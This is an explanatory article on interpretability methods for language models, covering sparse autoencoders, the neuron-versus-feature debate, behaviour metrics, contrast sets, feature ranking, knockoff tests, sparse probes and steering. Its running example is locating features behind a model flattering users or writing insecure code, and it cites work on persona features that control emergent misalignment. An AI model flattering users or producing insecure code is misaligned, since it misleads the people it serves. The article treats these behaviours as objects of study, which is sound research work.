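# Finding the features behind a model behaviour and summarising large feature sets

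## Features, dictionaries and the problem of scale

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Much of the work on language models consists of splitting a model's internal activity into features, which are units that each stand for one concept or play one role, and then finding out what those features do. One model can yield millions of features, far more than anyone can read. Researchers therefore need ways to find the few features behind a particular behaviour, such as flattering a user or writing insecure code, and to summarise the whole set when they want an overview of what the model represents.

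### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. A layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position, either in the residual stream or inside an MLP.

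A model's neurons are the hidden units of its MLPs. Each neuron produces a single number, and its direct effect is to add that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. This simple effect makes neurons the obvious thing to study. Early work on image models found some neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but also polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of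 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The usual explanation was superposition. A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out the hypothesis that networks use these extra directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, because the small overlaps between directions then cause little interference. If the hypothesis is right, each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts, so neurons are hard to interpret one by one.

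### Writing an activation as a sum of features

The standard response has been to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in a model. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer, the decoder, turns that list back into an approximation of the activation. Each position in the long list is a feature, and the full set of features for that place in the model is a dictionary. For an activation x, the SAE gives

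x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + e(x)

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature fires, and b is a fixed offset. The last piece, e(x), is the error term: the part of the activation that the features fail to rebuild.

In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ), where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

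‖e(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activations, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. λ sets the balance between the two. The second term includes the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ(x) and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.

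Another way to get sparsity is the TopK rule, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) studied in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The encoder computes a candidate value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. If k = 2 and the candidate values are 4.1, 0.3, 2.2 and 1.7, the encoder keeps only 4.1 and 2.2. The investigator thus chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning a penalty. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4o with k = 64. A drawback of TopK is that whether a feature fires depends on the other features' values. To remove this dependence, the same paper replaces TopK with a fixed threshold after training.

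Like an SAE, a transcoder has a sparse middle layer, but it predicts the output of a model component, usually an MLP, from that component's input. Its features therefore represent a step of computation, whereas an SAE's features describe the activation at a single point.

The error term can be large. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, which leaves up to 35% outside the features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing real activations at one layer with the output of a leading SAE of the time usually reduced next-token prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate rests on extrapolated scaling curves and concerns 2024 dictionaries, but a list of features from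 a newer dictionary will also miss any part of a behaviour that runs through the error term.

Dictionaries range widely in size. A small one for Google's Gemma 2 has about 16,000 features; Liu and Deng (2026) print examples numbered up to 16,382 in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never fired, which left the largest with some 12 million live features. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o, which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had 2.1 million features, all for a single layer. At a minute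 per feature, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one reader would need more than seventeen years to go through them. In a bigger dictionary, broad features can also split into narrower ones or stop firing where a narrower one fires instead, so a bigger dictionary doesn't simply add new concepts to the old ones.

### Reading and labelling one feature

The features an SAE finds are unlabelled. The most common way to interpret one is to run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. For one feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary, the top passages in Templeton and colleagues' sample were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also fired more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Reading only the top passages therefore makes the feature look more specific than reading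 the full range would.

A second method is to examine how the feature affects the output. The model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing its final residual stream with a vector for that token. An investigator can compare the feature's direction dᵢ with the same vectors and list the tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng show a Gemma 2 feature whose list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". They also tested whether such lists predict a feature's effects by setting features to zero on prompts where those features fired. For features with a coherent list, the score of the top listed token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 units, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features without one. However, only about a quarter of the Gemma 2 features had a coherent list by the thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, so the method reveals little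 about the rest.

A language model then turns this evidence into a label, a short description that a person can scan. One feature in Wang and colleagues' study is labelled "toxic persona: toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", and its promoted tokens include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". They wrote such descriptions from top passages, both by manual inspection and with an OpenAI model. The passages mattered because several of the features tracked a property of a whole stretch of text, such as a sarcastic tone, and fired on individual tokens that had no obvious connection with that property.

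Labels can be wrong, so researchers score them. They give a second model the label and a mix of passages where the feature does and does not fire, without the feature's actual activations. The second model predicts where the feature fires, and the label's score is how well the predictions match those activations. In some tests the model predicts only whether the feature fires in each passage (detection), while in others it predicts how strongly the feature fires at every token (simulation). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline that writes and scores labels for whole dictionaries, with five new scoring techniques.

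The meaning of a label's score depends on the passages used to calculate it. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each label fitted about 1,000 examples on which the feature fired. The labels fitted well where the feature fired strongly and less well where it fired weakly. This method tests whether the concept is present when the feature fires, but not whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, which they found harder to measure. For a feature that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, the label "famous landmarks" would fit every passage despite being much too broad.

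Even a label that predicts firing perfectly may miss the unit's effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper (a program for cracking passwords) and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The automatic description of when the neuron fires leaves the name out. Liu and Deng make the general point that labels drawn from top passages are correlational.

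Finding out what a unit causes requires intervening on it. Ablation means setting a feature to zero, or to its average value, to see what changes. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction while the model runs.

These methods handle one feature at a time, but the dictionary holds millions, which creates two further tasks, selection and description. In selection, the investigator starts from a behaviour and a number that measures it, and looks for the few features that drive it; Wang and colleagues ended with ten out of 2.1 million. In description, the investigator groups a large set of features without a single behaviour to guide the search. The summary of those groups should be accurate enough that a person can rely on it without reading every member. The investigator can test a selection by ablating or steering the chosen features and measuring the behaviour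 again. Description has no comparable test, and Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that no ground-truth labels exist even for single features.

### Neurons or learned features

For several years, most researchers assumed that they needed a learned dictionary to interpret language models. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. They built a method for tracing the steps behind an output directly through neurons. Cammarata's essay brought the dispute to a wider public in October. Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, had helped establish the older view while at OpenAI.

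Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence that single neurons mix unrelated features. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with no change in its size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In language models, Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", went on to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentage depends on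 the cut-off for weak firings and on what counts as a single job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, published the measurements in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron outputs to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text. Even a vague description can pass this test, because random text is an easy contrast. In a harder simulation test, a model predicted the neuron's strong firings token by token from the description alone. Replacing the real values with these predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable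 damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar view by examining what neurons contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

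Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised the narrower concern that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, while safety researchers care most about unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself.

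The most concrete reply concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within Goodfire's 2.9% loss budget. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's own sparsity figures come from one model and leave out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model needed 12% of its active neurons. A full account of one token would therefore involve a great many neurons, though these results don't show that any given neuron is hard to read.

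Learned features can also describe the residual stream, where attention writes its results, while neurons exist only inside MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, Goodfire could be correct about neurons and a dictionary would still be useful elsewhere in the model. Wang and colleagues say that their SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test and that they progressed faster than with simpler methods, though they did not compare it with neurons. Researchers also continue to build dictionaries for new models, and Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, lists SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

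Unlike dictionaries, neurons require no additional training and leave no error term. In Shone and Dunlap's practical tests, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The evidence so far supports treating neurons as a serious alternative to learned features, but it does not show that neurons can replace them everywhere, least of all in the residual stream.

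Using neurons instead of SAE features does little to reduce the amount of reading. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million neurons, roughly as many as the features in a large SAE dictionary. Tigges and colleagues themselves relied on attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each unit contributed to an output, and on agents to write the descriptions. An investigator who prefers neurons still has to pick out the few that drive a behaviour and summarise the rest.

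## Defining the behaviour and shortlisting features by their activity

An investigator who wants to find the features behind flattery must first choose a number that measures it. This number is the behaviour metric, and every later test depends on it. They then need texts that show the behaviour and comparison texts that don't. Running the model once over both sets records the activity of every feature in the dictionary, so ranking features by how much their activity differs between the sets takes little compute, even with millions of features. The top-ranked features are only candidates and still need causal tests.

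### Choosing a behaviour metric

Some behaviours come down to a choice between two tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary" and the tempting wrong one is "John". Their guide concerns patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another, but its advice on metrics applies more widely. The model's raw score for a token v is called its logit, z(v), and the model converts logits into probabilities:

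p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

The logit difference is z(Mary) − z(John). It equals log p(Mary) − log p(John), because the two probabilities share a denominator that cancels.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each part of the model shifts it by a roughly fixed amount through what that part adds to the residual stream, so partial contributions remain visible. Effects that raise both names equally cancel out, such as those of a component that only registers that a name comes next. However, the difference can also rise because "John" became less likely while "Mary" gained nothing. Suppose a model wrongly gives "John" a logit of 5 and "Mary" a logit of 1. An intervention that breaks the model and reduces both logits to 0 raises the difference from −4 to 0, which looks like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately.

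Flattery or insecure code rarely comes down to one token. For these, the investigator can use the log-probability of a whole completion y₁ … y_T after a prompt x:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Log-probability barely changes once the model assigns a probability near 1, even if its confidence keeps growing. It is also unspecific, since a component that makes all names more likely raises log p(Mary) too. In long completions, each extra token lowers the summed log-probability, and tokens that only carry style can outweigh the few that carry the behaviour. These problems are much smaller when the metric is the log-probability of a flattering answer minus that of a candid answer to the same prompt, with both answers about equally long.

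Raw probabilities and accuracy are riskier for exploration. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. In a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the last token of a fact's subject stood out from other positions by a ratio of 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference. Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so it can reflect the component that happened to push the answer across and miss others that contributed as much.

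A judge's score is a grade that a language model gives to text sampled from the model under study. It can capture behaviours that no fixed completion represents, and it is often closest to what the investigator cares about. However, the grade may reflect surface signs of the behaviour, coarse grades hide partial effects just as accuracy does, and repeated runs can disagree. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reran one setting of AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and obtained an average of 0.293, compared with the 0.191 originally reported. They suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge could explain the gap. AxBench's judge grades the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following separately, and the three grades are combined using a harmonic mean. This mean is low if any one grade is low, so incoherent text scores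 badly even when it is full of the target concept.

Gradient-based methods need a metric that varies smoothly with the model's activations, so they cannot use a judge's grade of sampled text. A practical compromise is to use a log-probability difference for the search and the judge for the final check, after confirming on a sample of prompts that the two agree.

### Building a contrast set

A contrast set can consist of matched prompts that differ in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", which isolates how the model handles the landmark. Comparing the English prompt with an Italian translation would isolate the language instead. Such comparisons do not reveal the parts of the model that handle what the two prompts share. For example, if one prompt names Angela Merkel as a leader and the other names Joe Biden, the comparison will not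 find the parts that deal with political leadership in general.

The other kind keeps the prompt fixed and varies the completion, for example by pairing the same request for feedback with either a flattering answer or a candid one. This suits behaviours that the prompt doesn't determine. Ideally, the model under study writes both answers, because the features active when it processes someone else's flattery may differ from those that lead it to flatter.

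A mismatch in topic can ruin either kind. Suppose an investigator collects four flattering answers, all about users' poems, and compares them with four plain answers about tax. The dictionary contains a poetry feature and a praise feature, with these invented activations:

| Texts | Poetry feature | Praise feature |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers about poems | 6, 8, 7, 7 (mean 7) | 3, 1, 2, 2 (mean 2) |
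| Plain answers about tax | 0, 1, 0, 1 (mean 0.5) | 0, 1, 0, 1 (mean 0.5) |
| Candid answers about the same poems | 7, 7, 8, 6 (mean 7) | 0, 1, 0, 1 (mean 0.5) |

Comparing the flattering texts with the tax answers gives a difference of 6.5 for the poetry feature and 1.5 for the praise feature, so the poetry feature ranks first. If the same texts are compared with candid answers about the same poems, the poetry feature's difference falls to 0 and the praise feature's stays at 1.5, which puts the praise feature first.

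Texts matched for topic can still differ in wording. Flattering answers contain words such as "brilliant", and a feature that responds only to those words would rank as highly as one that represents flattery. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this problem in supposed reasoning features. Earlier researchers had often found such features by comparing step-by-step solutions with direct answers, but step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let". Ma and colleagues took the 100 top-ranked features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the features they examined further, a language model wrote non-reasoning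 texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of these features met the strict definition of a reasoning feature, which required stability under paraphrase.

Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs might favour such cues. They model an activation as one stable cue plus a remainder that varies from text to text and spreads over many perpendicular directions. Under the sparsity penalty λ in the SAE's training objective, the best sparse code shrinks the component along each direction by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ is 0.4, the cue has size 1, and the remainder has a typical total size of 1 spread over 100 directions (about 0.1 in each), then the cue survives at 0.8, while their bound implies that the code keeps less than 6% of the remainder's squared size. Real SAE training is more complicated than this model, but the calculation shows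 how the features could lose the varied part of a behaviour and keep a recurring word.

The investigator also has to match length and token position. Features fire on tokens, so each text has to be reduced to one number per feature. Summing a feature's activations over tokens gives a total that grows with length, and averaging them dilutes a feature that fires once in a long text. Ma and colleagues took the maximum over tokens to reduce the effect of length, although a longer text still gives a feature more chances to fire.

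Reading only the last token avoids this but makes the result depend on how the texts end. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The feature fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and in that dataset the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Early tokens can distort results too, so O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) left them out when they analysed their dictionaries' errors in *Resurrecting the Salmon*.

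Varying the topic widely is useful alongside matching it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a search for features involved in four tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. The researchers kept a feature only if it was active on at least 90% of all examples and also on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the prompt families. Between 4 and 78 features passed for each combination of task and SAE type. This filter removes features tied to one topic, because they stop firing when the topic changes. Features that fire on nearly all text still pass, so comparison texts are still needed.

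The investigator should set some prompts aside before ranking the features. Among thousands of features, a few will top the list by luck, and their scores will drop on prompts not used in the ranking. A random split is too lenient because both halves share the quirks of the full set; the punctuation feature would have passed such a test easily. Holding out whole topics, phrasings or languages is better. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but when they translated the test prompts into French, its AUC was only 0.64 and it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

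### Searching the labels

If the dictionary has labels, searching them is the quickest method and requires no contrast set. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) convert a query and all the labels into vectors that represent their meaning, take the labels closest to the query, and optionally have a language model rerank them. Skipping the reranking made their results slightly worse. They used the chosen features to retrieve texts by their properties. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a standard search returned a document that discussed loops, while the feature-based search returned one that repeated itself.

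Label search fails when a label is wrong or missing. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for Italy would have missed it. Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features from Goodfire and could find labels for only 61,521. They suggest the shortfall may reflect Goodfire's decision to remove many harmful features. If so, the missing entries include features that someone investigating dangerous behaviour most needs to find. Label search is best used to add candidates to a shortlist that also draws on activity.

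### Differences in activity

The simplest activity ranking subtracts one average from another:

Δᵢ = (mean of fᵢ over texts with the behaviour) − (mean of fᵢ over comparison texts)

Kantamneni and colleagues rank features by the absolute size of Δᵢ, so the shortlist also includes features that become less active during the behaviour. Because Δᵢ is in units of activation, it favours features that generally fire strongly. Comparing how often each feature fires instead gives weak and strong firings equal weight.

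Jiang and colleagues used feature frequencies to compare collections of text. They fed each text to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its SAE features fired on more than one token. For each feature, they then subtracted the share of texts with that feature in one collection from the share in the other. They first tested this on collections with known differences, such as film genres and deliberate changes of tone. A model graded how closely the top five features matched the known difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The grades averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

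Some shortlisted features can still have labels that seem unrelated to the behaviour. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the project, lists the top three features for answers rewritten in an "organized" tone. Two concern question-and-answer formats, and the third is labelled as Qt (a software framework) and other technology terms beginning with Q. All three plausibly respond to the letter Q in "Q:" and "A:" headings, which an investigator would notice only by reading the texts.

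For comparisons without a known answer, Jiang and colleagues relabelled the top 200 features, used a language model to summarise them into at most ten hypotheses, and had a judge check every response for each hypothesised property. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in prompts 20 percentage points more often than any of nine other models. Baselines in which a language model compared responses directly found smaller differences on average and used about two to eight times as many tokens. When comparing several models, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens and the baselines more than 25 million, partly because feature activations can be reused.

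The features in these experiments belong to the reader model, so they describe Grok-4's text but don't show what happened inside Grok-4. The method is useful for discovering which behaviour to study, but finding the internal source of that behaviour requires a dictionary for the model that produced it.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined how well activity rankings pick features for steering. They ranked features by difference in mean activation, difference in firing frequency, a combination of the two, and mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activity reveals about the behaviour. They then steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B with between 100 and 1,500 top-ranked features. As the number of features increased, steering success rose at first, then levelled off or fell. They also made 32 random draws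 of 50 features from ranks 50 to 150, adding each draw to the top 50. Some of the resulting sets steered more successfully than the original top 100.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to feature splitting. When a dictionary divides one concept among several similar features, some may rank high and others low even though all of them steer the model about equally well. Liu and colleagues therefore start with the top-ranked features, search a larger pool of candidates for others that point in similar directions, and add these, giving less weight to the less similar ones. Across two models, three tasks and four rankings, this raised success rates by between almost nothing and 4.5 percentage points. The gains are modest, but it is easy to look for close neighbours of the top features before discarding the rest of the list.

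### Correlation

Splitting texts into two groups throws information away when the behaviour comes in degrees. If a judge has graded each answer's flattery from 1 to 10, the investigator can instead calculate the correlation between a feature's activation and the grade:

rᵢ = cov(fᵢ, grade) / (sd(fᵢ) × sd(grade))

Correlation measures how closely a feature's activity and the behaviour's grade follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It can miss a feature that switches on only at the highest grades, which mutual information would be more likely to catch. Correlation is also affected by confounds in the texts. If flattering answers are longer, a feature that fires on long answers will correlate with flattery.

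Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of features that had unrelated labels but occurred together more often than chance. In a sample of 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX formatting in the prompt correlated with features for "hope" in the response. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", in answers to maths problems. The researchers then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and confirmed that it had learned to produce the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character. The phrase sometimes appeared even in answers to coding problems of that form.

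### Tests for each feature and false discoveries

A raw difference in means says nothing about how much a feature varies from text to text. Ma and colleagues rank features by Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the pooled standard deviation s within the two groups:

dᵢ = Δᵢ / sᵢ

They also tried AUC and the ratio of firing frequencies, and found consistent results. None of these measures corrects a bad contrast. In the poetry example, when the comparison texts are about tax, d is about 9.2 for the poetry feature and 2.1 for the praise feature, so the wrong feature still ranks higher.

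Testing many features creates a further problem. With 32,000 features and a 5% significance threshold, about 1,600 would pass by chance even if none had anything to do with the behaviour. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method for controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are false positives. For each feature, the method generates a synthetic copy that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the behaviour. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together. If βⱼ is the weight it gives feature j and β̃ⱼ the weight it gives the copy, the feature's score is

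Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A feature with no real link to the behaviour is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are flukes. For a target rate q, the method selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this to the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features tested passed. This means at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

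Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active features in a dictionary of 32,768, which left out rare ones. Enkhbayar also built the copies by assuming that activations follow a normal distribution. That describes them poorly because most are zero, and the guarantee is only as good as the approximation. The paper describes the 383 rejected features as noise, but the test can also reject a feature because another one carries the same information. Knockoffs also protect only against chance associations. In the unmatched poetry contrast, the poetry feature does predict the flattering group, so a knockoff test would be right to select it.

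### Sparse probes

The rankings so far mostly score features one at a time. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A sparse probe uses only a few features, so it can find a small set that predicts the property together. Kantamneni and colleagues shortlist the k features with the largest mean differences, usually with k set to 16 or 128, and train a logistic regression on them with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The features with large weights become the candidates. If two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty may push one of their weights to zero, so a zero weight is only weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

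Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes that read the raw activations, on 113 datasets and mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved performance when the best method for each dataset was chosen on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen on 14 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also gave no average benefit when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In separate direct comparisons, SAE probes did not beat ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts.

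One apparent success of SAE probes depended on a weak baseline. SAE probes that used every token beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of the 60 datasets tested. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, that share fell to 8.7%.

An investigator who only wants to detect a behaviour therefore has little reason to prefer an SAE probe. An SAE probe is useful for selecting features because it breaks a prediction into parts that a person can inspect. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed the punctuation problem by reading the top features, and found mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset the same way, although they later found both with ordinary probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature that helps a classifier may not show what the original model computes.

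### Features that detect and features that act

A shortlist drawn from activity tends to include features that recognise something in the input but do little to the output. Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. Both measures start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that also appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the listed token that then ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size |V|, they calculate

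P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

and the output score is the rise in P that the amplification causes. It takes about one run of the model per feature and no examples of the behaviour.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. A layer 8 feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school". A layer 22 feature that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair.

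Filtering by output score improved steering. Without a filter, the steered models produced a token from the feature's list about 0.5 to 0.6 times per short text on average; keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. A much looser threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of the features. Part of this improvement is built in, because the output score and the measure of success both use the same token list. AxBench, whose judge doesn't use that list, provides a more independent test on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

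| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, based on comparing their filtered results with AxBench's published ones. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filtered score was about 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The filtered averages also exclude the concepts whose features failed the filter. The scores still rose at both layers, which supports checking how a feature affects the output before steering with it, even if it looks relevant.

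A feature with a low output score may still be worth keeping. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they may play intermediate roles. A feature that changes a model's tone over a whole answer could also matter without promoting any particular token on a neutral prompt. The gradient-based methods in the next section estimate a feature's effect on the chosen behaviour itself, which activity alone doesn't determine.

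### When the dictionary lacks the feature

Sometimes no feature separates the held-out texts well. Training an ordinary probe on the raw activations at the same layer can help explain why. If the probe fails too, the model may not represent the behaviour there in a form that a simple probe can detect, and the investigator should try another layer or rebuild the contrast. If the probe succeeds, the information is present but the dictionary has missed it or spread it over many features. This can happen even in very large dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features.

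If the concept is scattered over several features, the investigator can treat them as a group, starting with the neighbours of the best candidate. If the concept is missing, a larger dictionary may help, but training one on text from the relevant domain is often more direct, because a general dictionary has a limited number of features and most of them represent patterns common across domains.

O'Neill and colleagues tested this with medicine. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (some 50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose dictionaries for the same models. At similar sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance in the activations and yielded specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. The comparison favours the medical SAEs because they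 were trained on the kind of text a medical investigator cares about, while Gemma Scope has to cover all kinds of text. The result supports training a dictionary for a known domain, but gives no reason to expect that dictionary to work on other text.

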